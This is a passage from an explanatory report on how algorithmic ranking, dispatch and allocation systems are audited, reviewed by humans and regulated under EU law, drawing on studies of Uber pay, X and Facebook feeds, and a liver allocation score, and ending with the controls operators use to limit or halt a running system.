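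Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer (the organisation that used the AI system) what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the supplier does not have to answer these requests but must give the deployer the information needed to answer them. The right covers systems that the Act lists as high-risk in fields such as employment and access to essential services. It excludes safety components of road traffic, energy and water systems, and therefore some routing systems that serve as infrastructure.

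Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so read literally, it may already apply. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a person who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would probably have difficulty, and it is safer to plan for the later date.

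Neither right extends to the pattern across outcomes. In a similar liver allocation scheme in the EU, a 30-year-old could learn why she scored 706 without learning that people over 60 typically score almost twice as much.

### Whether seeing inside a system is enough

Ananny and Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* that people who can see how a system works can't necessarily govern it, though many calls for transparency assume they can. They list ten limits of transparency. Information may make no difference if the people who receive it have no power to act on it. Disclosure can also bury important facts among irrelevant details, people can see a system without understanding it, and systems can change after someone inspects them. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine the people, institutions and software together than look only inside the software.

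The liver scheme supports them on each of these points. The patient group saw the problem with the five-year limit in 2015 but couldn't change it. Public descriptions featured the 28 inputs prominently, although what the models predicted mattered more for younger patients. Anyone could read the coefficients without noticing the error about cancer. The published rule was not always the one in use. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change affected how many patients appeared as candidates until NHSBT removed it eight days later.

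Disclosure is insufficient, but it may still be necessary. National figures could show that cancer patients were doing badly, but to establish that the score contributed, Attia and colleagues had to run the formula on patients who differed only in their cancer. That would have been much harder if the formula had been secret. For individual challenges, PSC Support argues that an appeal can't work unless patients can see and understand their own score.

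The most useful disclosure in this case was an online calculator that ran the same calculation. Meredith learned more by changing the age in it than she could have from the list of inputs, without needing to understand the statistics. A calculator for courier dispatch would be less informative, because a courier could enter only their own position. Someone would need the operator's records of the whole pool to see why an order went to another courier.

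## What audits and experiments have found

Operators rarely let outsiders see records of a whole pool, so researchers usually work with partial records. Some carry out audits, which are structured tests of a system against a stated standard, with or without the operator's data. Others run experiments, in which they change something, such as the order of posts in a feed, and compare people who got the change with people who did not. Better access lets researchers answer more questions but makes them depend more on the company they are studying.

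### Test accounts

Posing as a customer is the audit method that needs the least access. Researchers set up accounts or copies of an app, control what each one does, and record the results. If two accounts differ only in location and get different prices, location is the likely reason.

For *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015) ran 43 simulated copies of the ride-hailing app in San Francisco and Manhattan for four weeks. They recorded the nearby cars and the surge multiplier, which raised fares when demand was high. The multiplier changed every five minutes and differed between fixed areas, so a passenger could sometimes get a cheaper ride by walking into the next area.

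The 2015 study of Uber relied on the passenger's app, which didn't show what drivers earned or why one driver got a request instead of another, so the researchers couldn't study either. Its results are also out of date, since Uber has changed how it sets prices. Test accounts are a poor guide to feeds, because feeds respond to years of a person's clicks and a test account has only an invented history.

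### Records donated by drivers

Under the GDPR, which the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU, drivers have a legal right to request a copy of the data a company holds about them, which is more than any app shows them. Patterns that are hard to see in one driver's file can become clear when several hundred files are combined.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed such files from 258 Uber drivers in the UK, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, made the requests on the drivers' behalf. Drivers helped decide what to measure and were especially concerned about dynamic pricing, which Uber introduced in London in early 2023. Before then, Uber took a fixed share of every fare, most recently 25%. Under dynamic pricing, Uber sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for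 each trip, and no longer shows drivers the fare.

An Uber spokesman had said that the company's share of fares remained stable. The mean was still 25%, but the median had risen to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. Uber also took a larger share of expensive fares, which the mean of the percentages doesn't reflect. For example, if Uber took 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the mean would be 25%, but Uber would keep £17 of the £50, or 34%.

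Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver but before its other costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70. They mention no adjustment for inflation, which was high in those years, so the real rise was probably smaller.

Drivers' average hourly pay also fell, from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and counting the time they spent waiting for a job. Uber counts only the time a driver spends on the way to a passenger or carrying one. By that measure pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91, because it leaves out the longer waits. Of the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour than before.

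The study can't establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recently taken on many new drivers, which would also lengthen waits. The 258 volunteers came from a workforce of about 100,000, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to sign up.

Although pay was found to have become less predictable, drivers may be able to learn the new pattern. A statistical model fitted to trips from 2022 failed completely to predict pay in 2023, so what drivers had learned about pay no longer applied. But a model fitted to 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well.

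A similar American project, *FairFare* (2025), collected records of 76,625 rides, donated by 45 drivers. Passengers paid an average of $24.71, while drivers received $13.60 in base pay and $2.82 in tips. According to Binns and colleagues, the project influenced a Colorado law requiring platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride.

These records come from the company's own systems, so they can contain figures that don't appear on any screen. But a driver's file covers only that driver's work. It doesn't list the other drivers who were free nearby when a trip was assigned, so it can't show why one of them got it.

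### Re-ranking a feed in the browser

Measuring how a different ranking would affect people requires changing the ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this without X's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*. They built an extension for Chrome and Edge that intercepted a participant's For You feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored the political posts. The extension then displayed the feed in a new order. This process added about three seconds when the feed first opened.

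The model checked each political post for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile partisan content, such as support for undemocratic practices. The researchers classed a post as polarising if it contained at least four of them. They recruited American users in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved polarising posts far down the feed for one group. For another group, it inserted polarising posts from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group, which kept the usual order.

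At the end of the experiment, people who had seen fewer polarising posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American society. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.11-degree increase runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero.

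Participants who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers found no significant change in how often people liked or reposted content or how long they spent on the site. This is relevant to the objection that a calmer feed would drive users away from a platform, although a week is too short to settle it. *Science* published a version of the study in 2025.

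The extension could only rearrange posts that X had already sent, and it worked only in a browser, not in X's phone app. The experiment also measured the effect of a ranking that the researchers had designed, so it doesn't show whether X's own ranking makes people more hostile.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking. In 2023, X already let users choose between the For You feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

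The table gives the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points, relative to staying on the same feed. Only the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
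| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back, probably because people on the For You feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in the chronological feed. The algorithm also showed people much less news. In the feeds that some participants recorded, news organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one.

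Neither feed switch had a detectable effect on hostility between the parties. This is compatible with the findings of Piccardi and colleagues, who targeted one kind of post, because switching feeds changes many things at once.

Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that working independently of X limited their study. They had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and their sample was smaller than X could have provided. The effects in the first column come from about 1,200 people who had already chosen the chronological feed and who may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

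### An operator's internal records

Internal records can show what a score was built to predict and whether that target was sensible, which experiments that change a feed from outside can't. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study to use internal records this way. It examined records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large American hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital used commercial software to choose patients for a programme of extra care, and patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

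At that threshold, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. The software used each patient's predicted medical costs as a measure of need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the software ranked them as healthier. Giving equally ill patients an equal chance of selection would have raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

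An audit that checked only whether the software predicted costs accurately would have missed the problem. The researchers could see it because they had the scores, costs and medical records for the same people. They then trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

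The supplier repeated the analysis on national data covering 3.7 million patients. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with costs cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. These figures show who would qualify for extra care but don't measure whether anyone became healthier as a result. Recorded illness is also an imperfect target, because people who seldom see a doctor get fewer diagnoses.

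Obermeyer and several colleagues later worked with other health care organisations, and their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) reports similar mismatches between what software predicted and what its users cared about. The five-year limit in the UK's liver score was a related fault.

Internal records are good for finding this kind of mismatch because they contain everyone the system scored. They are less helpful for predicting how people would react to a new rule, which usually requires an experiment.

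### Experiments run with the operator

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run experiments with outside academics. The two sides designed the project together. According to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later study from the project, the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan, and Meta and the research organisation NORC collected the data.

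In the experiment most relevant to ranking, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feed with a chronological one for three months. The journalist Ingram puts the sample at more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram. People saw different content and used the platforms less, but the change had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. A second experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users, and this also had no detectable effect on their opinions (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Removing political adverts made no detectable difference either.

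In NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, the project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months might have been too short, or the platforms might already have been around for too long. Some readers went further and took the results as evidence that feeds don't influence politics.

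The results from X support the second possibility. If a feed affects people by changing whom they follow, removing the algorithm for long-standing users would reveal little about its effect. Gauthier and colleagues make this argument about the 2020 experiments, but it remains an inference because nobody has tested whether switching the algorithm on would change opinions on Facebook.

### When the system changes during the study

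Guess and colleagues also found that people on the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people on the usual feed, which suggested that Facebook's algorithm normally protects users from misinformation. In a September 2024 letter in *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that the algorithm had not been in its normal state. Jackson (2024) explains in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that Meta made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud.

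The changes affected the usual feed, which was the experiment's control condition. Bagchi and colleagues examined how often people viewed more than a thousand news sources and estimated that exposure to untrustworthy ones fell by about 24%. A reader who didn't know about the changes could mistake the effect of a short-lived emergency version for that of the ordinary algorithm.

Guess and colleagues assigned feeds at random, and both groups used them during the same months, so their comparison is valid for the emergency version of the algorithm that Meta was running at the time. Random assignment doesn't show what effect the algorithm has in ordinary months, which is what most people want to know. The lack of effect on attitudes that autumn could be specific to the emergency version.

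A separate dispute concerned another paper from the project, in which researchers concluded that Facebook's ranking increased the political segregation of the news people saw. A letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), replied that the evidence pointed to no such increase overall. Researchers had unusually good data because the operator cooperated, but they still disagreed about what the data meant.

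When researchers run an experiment without the operator's involvement, the algorithm can also change during or after the study, and the change can be harder to spot. Gauthier and colleagues warn that X could have altered its algorithm during their study without their knowledge. By the time their results on the 2023 feed appeared, X had published code for a newer version.

An operator's records can change, as well as its system. In February 2022, a field in Uber's files that had contained the passenger's fare began to hold something else, so Binns and colleagues had no figures for Uber's share during the year before dynamic pricing. A finding about such a system needs a date and, where possible, a version number. Before relying on it later, a regulator has to check that the operator is still running a similar system.

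### Researchers' right to data under Article 40

Independent research became harder after 2023. X withdrew academics' free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is meant to give researchers a right to access platform data. It covers the about 25 platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU.

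Under the article, researchers apply to the platform for public data, such as posts anyone can read. For non-public data, they need approval from a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, which has been possible since late October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also show that their project concerns a systemic risk to the EU, such as harm to elections, and that they need the data for it. They don't have to be based in the EU.

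In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's application, one of the earliest, for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Some of the data was public but hard to obtain, and some was internal, such as guidelines for enforcing TikTok's rules. The team, two computer scientists and a lawyer, applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened. The refusal came from Ireland, where TikTok has its EU base, on 19 February 2026.

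The application failed on five of seven grounds. For example, the team had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods, or proved that they could keep the data secure. They had also not proved that they were researchers, because they had sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator doesn't officially use. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had prepared the request like a grant application, and concluded that it was closer to a legal case, which needs a university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

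By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications from researchers seeking platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). No researcher had obtained any data at that point, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS that there was still no approval on 16 September. Almost a year after it opened, this access route had not yet produced any evidence about a ranking system.

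Researchers have had more success with public data, though getting it from X took a court order. X had accepted only 4.7% of requests for access, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, free use of its public data until the end of June for research on the Hungarian elections.

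On 15 July the Commission accepted X's plan to provide free data access, process requests faster and let eligible researchers collect public posts automatically. Samuel (2026) points out in *X's Data Access Remedies* that the plan's details remain secret, so researchers will have to apply for access to find out whether X keeps its promises.

Article 40 also leaves out most of the systems described here, including the software that ranks liver patients and a hospital's choice of patients for extra care. It covers a delivery app only if the app is large enough. Workers at smaller companies still depend on requests for their own data, as Uber's drivers did.

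### Questions only the operator can answer

An experiment on a few thousand people can't show what would happen if everyone's ranking changed. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down the feeds of a few hundred users, the people who wrote those posts would hardly have noticed. If X did this for everyone, some of them might write differently. The problem is worse in courier dispatch, because giving some couriers more orders leaves fewer for the rest, and in a small trial this shift could look like an improvement. Google's traffic tests avoided the problem by applying changes to whole cities at once, which an outsider couldn't have done.

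Only the operator has the records of the whole pool needed to explain why one courier or patient lost out to another. Only the operator can also produce a full history of which version ran on which day. Bagchi and colleagues detected a change in Facebook's ranking from outside, but Meta could have given the dates and settings.

Platforms also constantly test new features and rankings on their users. According to Bruns, researchers asked for data on these tests while the EU was working out how Article 40 should operate. The data would show which effects a company had measured before choosing a version, and whether it had looked for harm.

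## Human review of single decisions

In human review, a person examines one automated decision and has the power to change it. This helps a driver whose account has just been closed far more than a study of the whole platform would, because the reviewer can reopen the account if closing it was a mistake. European law relies heavily on human review, although such review suits account closures much better than feeds or dispatch.

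### What a reviewer needs

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to distinguish real review from rubber-stamping. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on official guidelines, research, court decisions and its staff's experience. The final guidance, published in July 2025, requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

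In practice, a reviewer needs information, the competence to judge it, enough time, the authority to change the result, and a result that can still change. The table applies these conditions to four decisions.

| | Post in a feed | Dispatched order | Account closure | Organ offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Scores of all the competing posts | Position of every courier and order at that moment | Trip records, complaints and the driver's explanation | Medical records of donor and patient |
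| Competence | No agreed right answer | Experience of dispatching | Knowledge of fraud and of the platform's rules | Transplant medicine |
| Time | A fraction of a second | Seconds | Days, though the driver may lose income meanwhile | A few hours at most |
| Authority | Staff could move the post | Support workers may lack it | The company can grant it | Doctors can decline for their own patient |
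| Still open to change | Not after the user scrolls past | Not after the courier delivers the food | Yes, and the company can repay lost earnings | Until surgery begins |

Only the account closure comfortably meets every condition. The organ offer comes close, but the doctors reviewing it see only the patient the software picked. They can turn down a liver that doesn't suit that patient. The younger patients whom the UK's liver score ranked too low never received an offer, so their doctors had nothing to review.

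Dispatch decisions are also hard to review one at a time, because a reviewer who gives an order to courier A has to take it from courier B, who may have an equally good claim. By contrast, reopening one driver's account among thousands has very little effect on anyone else, so a reviewer can decide that case on its own facts.

### How many reviewers it would take

As an illustration, suppose a service makes ten million decisions a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each. An eight-hour shift has 480 minutes, so the service would need

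10,000,000 / 480 ≈ 21,000 reviewers

on duty every day, without breaks. For Meituan's 60 million daily orders, the figure would be 125,000. A minute would also be far too short to work out who else was in the pool.

The service could instead review only its rare and serious decisions. If it closed 2,000 accounts a day, 125 people could review every closure, spending half an hour on each. It could also check a random sample of all decisions. Checking one in a thousand would take about 21 people. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the sample would contain about 100 mistakes a day, enough to estimate the error rate well, but it would not directly help the other 99,900 people who received a wrong decision that day.

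### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

These sums hold only if reviewers recognise a mistake when they see one. People tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In an early experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flying task and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

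Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans to classify, along with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced group classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

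Teaching people about AI may not be enough either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to assess its output critically. Their study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave one group sound advice from a language model and the other advice with deliberate errors in half the cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

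A hiring experiment comes closer to the ranking systems employers use. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose applicants for 16 occupations. People who worked without AI, or with AI recommendations that favoured no race, chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The participants weren't making real hires, and a recruiter who had to work with the new colleague might take more care.

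*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined real decisions at an American child welfare hotline, where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. They could check the score against other information about the family, which a reviewer who sees only a score and an "approve" button cannot do.

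In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. He argues that the policies can also do harm, because an agency can use a reviewer's presence to justify a faulty system, shifting blame from the people who chose the system to the worker who approved its output. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting a system, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public or its representatives would then have to approve it.

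Defenders of review can accept the experimental evidence, because part of their case does not depend on how often reviewers change a result. On this view, a driver who loses their work deserves a hearing from someone who can listen and reply, even if the decision turns out to be right, because treating a person only as a row of data is disrespectful in itself. Green's objection still applies, since a hearing before someone with no power to change the result does little for a person's dignity.

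Review can also expose faults in the software. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) describe a survey of platform workers in Texas by their organisation, Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on what workers reported, and its respondents may not be typical. Even so, a platform that had to reverse close to half of its deactivations would have good reason to change the software as well as reopen the accounts.

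A low reversal rate may mean that the software is nearly always right or that reviewers are deferring to it. An operator can find out which by adding cases with known mistakes to the reviewers' queue, as airports test baggage screeners with false images of weapons.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case, allows significant decisions based solely on automated processing only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has given explicit consent. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the person's accompanying rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and challenge the decision.

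In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking this rule. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software deactivated drivers temporarily if it suspected fraud or if their customer ratings were too low, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The French regulator, CNIL, received the drivers' complaint, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

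Uber disputes this, saying it did not permanently deactivate such accounts without human review, according to NDTV Profit's *Uber Faces $966-Million Fine For Suspending Drivers Through Automated Systems*. It has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The Dutch authority accepts that the violations have stopped, but the drivers, who complained in 2020, waited six years for a decision on whether a person should have reviewed their cases.

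Article 22 applies only when no person is meaningfully involved in a decision, so a company may try to avoid it by hiring someone to click "approve". The Dutch guidance tries to prevent this. Its draft required reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

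In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the article as a set of conditions for automated decisions. The change would allow a company to decide by software alone even where a human could have made the decision. By March 2026 a draft compromise among member states appeared to have dropped this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

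Article 14 of the AI Act covers an earlier stage, the design of high-risk systems. The supplier must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its results and stop it. These duties will not apply before December 2027. Article 14 also doesn't give individuals a right to have their own cases reviewed, which Article 22 of the GDPR does, but only for sufficiently serious decisions.

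### What Italian authorities ordered

Case-by-case review would have done little for Deliveroo couriers in Bologna. The company let couriers with high scores book their shifts first, and took points from those who missed a booked shift or cancelled late. In December 2020 a Bologna court ruled that the system was unlawfully discriminatory because it penalised couriers even if they had been ill or on strike.

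The problem was a rule that ignored the reason for an absence, so the software could have calculated every courier's score correctly and still produced this result. The court noted that Deliveroo made exceptions in a few situations, such as a technical fault in the app. The company could therefore have taken reasons into account. The court ordered it to pay €50,000 to the unions that had brought the case and to publish the ruling. Deliveroo had already abandoned the booking system, so the couriers' main gain was a precedent.

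Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice ordered changes at Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo. Foodinho used a score to decide which couriers could book shifts first. In 2021 the Garante fined it €2.6 million and ordered it to give couriers a way to obtain human intervention and contest automated decisions. The Garante also ordered two measures for the system as a whole, which were to check that the company's data were accurate and to prevent customer ratings from causing discrimination.

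In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million, in a case covering more than 35,000 couriers. It again found that the company's scoring and order assignment lacked the safeguards the GDPR requires for automated decisions. This time it ordered Foodinho to rewrite the messages sent to couriers whose accounts were blocked, and banned the company from using facial recognition to check couriers' identity. Some of the faults remained three years after the first order, so the Garante's power to demand human review had not guaranteed that couriers would get it.

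### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, puts both kinds of duty in one law for delivery, ride-hailing and other work found through platforms. It also makes it easier for these workers to claim employee status. Most of its rules on software also protect genuinely self-employed workers, as The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) points out, so a company can't avoid those rules by showing that its workers aren't employees.

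Article 2 covers software that takes or supports decisions with a significant effect on workers, expressly including decisions about access to work assignments and the pricing of each assignment. Because it includes software that only supports decisions, it is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR and still covers a company that has a person approve each result.

Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers in writing the main factors the software considers, the weight of each, and how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the decisions. Workers must get a concise version by their first working day and can request the details. Workers' representatives must get the full version before the company introduces the system or makes changes that affect working conditions. Under such a rule, unions in Bologna could have asked, before any courier lost a shift, why a day's illness lowered a score. Article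 13 also requires platforms to consult representatives about substantial changes, though the representatives have no veto. They can bring an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's costs if they are proportionate.

Article 10 of the EU Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved. Platforms must have enough staff to do this, with the training and authority to override the software. They may not dismiss or discipline staff for doing this work, which matters because reviewers who fear for their jobs have little real authority. A human being must also take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The directive doesn't specify whether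 that includes leaving an account open but sending it almost no orders, so a court may eventually have to decide.

Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that the software made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to do the job. For suspensions, refused payments and other serious decisions, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A worker who requests a review must get a written reply within two weeks.

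If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it can't. This deadline can pass before the platform has to answer a request for review. A courier who asks for a review ten days after a suspension may have to wait until day 24 for a reply, but the correction was due by day 14.

The directive also links the review of single decisions to the evaluation of the system. Under Article 11, a platform that finds it has infringed one worker's rights must take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, including, if appropriate, changing the software or ceasing to use it. Article 10 imposes the same duty when an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of rights. One courier's successful complaint about sick leave could therefore require the platform to change the rule for everyone. This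 duty would not help couriers whose pay fell equally because the company had changed its objective, unless the change also infringed their rights.

The platform still carries out the evaluation itself, so it matters who can check it. Workers' representatives receive the results, and national authorities can request them. Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 on data protection matters and can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum. Article 21 lets courts order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information. A judge could use this power to obtain records of the whole pool of couriers and orders.

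### After the December 2026 deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted three that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight, including Germany, had not published a draft. On 3 December, Stawiska put the number at four in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) lists Lithuania as the fourth. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive.

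The Brussels Times reported that the Commission urged the other countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can send them warning letters and then take them to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, as employers' groups have asked. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute was less alarmed about the delays, since some of the late countries had elections. But she warned that Czechia might use the new law to reduce protection for other workers.

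In countries that are late to implement the directive, couriers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their parliament acts. The GDPR already applies there directly, so a courier in Berlin could use it to contest an account closure that no person had considered, but couldn't yet use the directive to make the company evaluate its dispatch software.

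## How operators limit, halt and replace a running system

Reopening one courier's account doesn't change the software that closed it. The company that operates the software can check the data going in, change the formula, limit what it does, or switch it off and use something simpler, all without waiting for a regulator's order. But each measure misses some faults, and switching off a system that many people depend on can do more harm than leaving it on.

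### Seven controls and what they miss

The table uses invented examples to follow an order through courier dispatch software, from the incoming data to the point where a replacement has to take over.

| Control | Example | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | Reject a courier position more than two minutes old | Missing, outdated or impossible data | Wrong data that look plausible |
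| Objective weight | Put more weight on late orders | A poor balance between aims | Errors in the estimates the formula uses |
| Constraint | Never leave an order waiting for over an hour | Extreme results that someone foresaw | Small harms to many people, each within the limit |
| Rate limit | Close no more than 20 accounts an hour | A sudden flood of decisions, whatever the cause | Slow, steady faults |
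| Staged release with a comparison group | Try a new version in 5% of cities first | Faults that show up quickly in a small trial | Rare or slow effects, and those that appear only at full scale |
| Automatic halt | Stop if cancellations triple within five minutes | Sudden failures that affect a measured quantity | Harm that nobody measures |
| Fallback | Offer each order to the nearest free courier | Failures confined to the main software | Failures in something both versions need, such as the map |

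Rate limits and automatic halts work even if nobody knows what has gone wrong, so they help against unforeseen faults, but they also cause false alarms. If heavy rain tripled cancellations on New Year's Eve, an automatic halt would shut down software that was working properly on the busiest night of the year. Weights and constraints require someone to identify the problem first, but they can correct software that works as intended and still treats one group badly, as the UK's liver score did.

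### When to halt

Infrastructure is expensive to stop because other activities depend on it. If a video site switches off its recommendations, viewers can still search for something to watch, but people who have called an ambulance can't easily find another one. Work also piles up during a stop, and may all arrive at once when the system restarts. Halting therefore helps only if

expected harm of continuing > expected harm on the fallback + cost of switching.

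Suppose an ambulance service takes 60 calls an hour. A fault in its dispatch software sends one caller in five an ambulance from too far away, which adds ten minutes to the wait. That comes to 12 × 10 = 120 extra minutes of waiting per hour. As a fallback, staff can pick the nearest ambulance from a map and give instructions by radio, which adds one minute to every call, or 60 minutes per hour. Calls also queue while staff change over, at a one-off cost of 90 minutes. If the repair takes three hours,

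continuing costs 3 × 120 = 360 minutes, and halting costs 3 × 60 + 90 = 270 minutes,

so the service should halt. If the repair takes only one hour, it should carry on, because halting would cost 150 minutes and continuing only 120. Managers seldom know at the start how long a repair will take.

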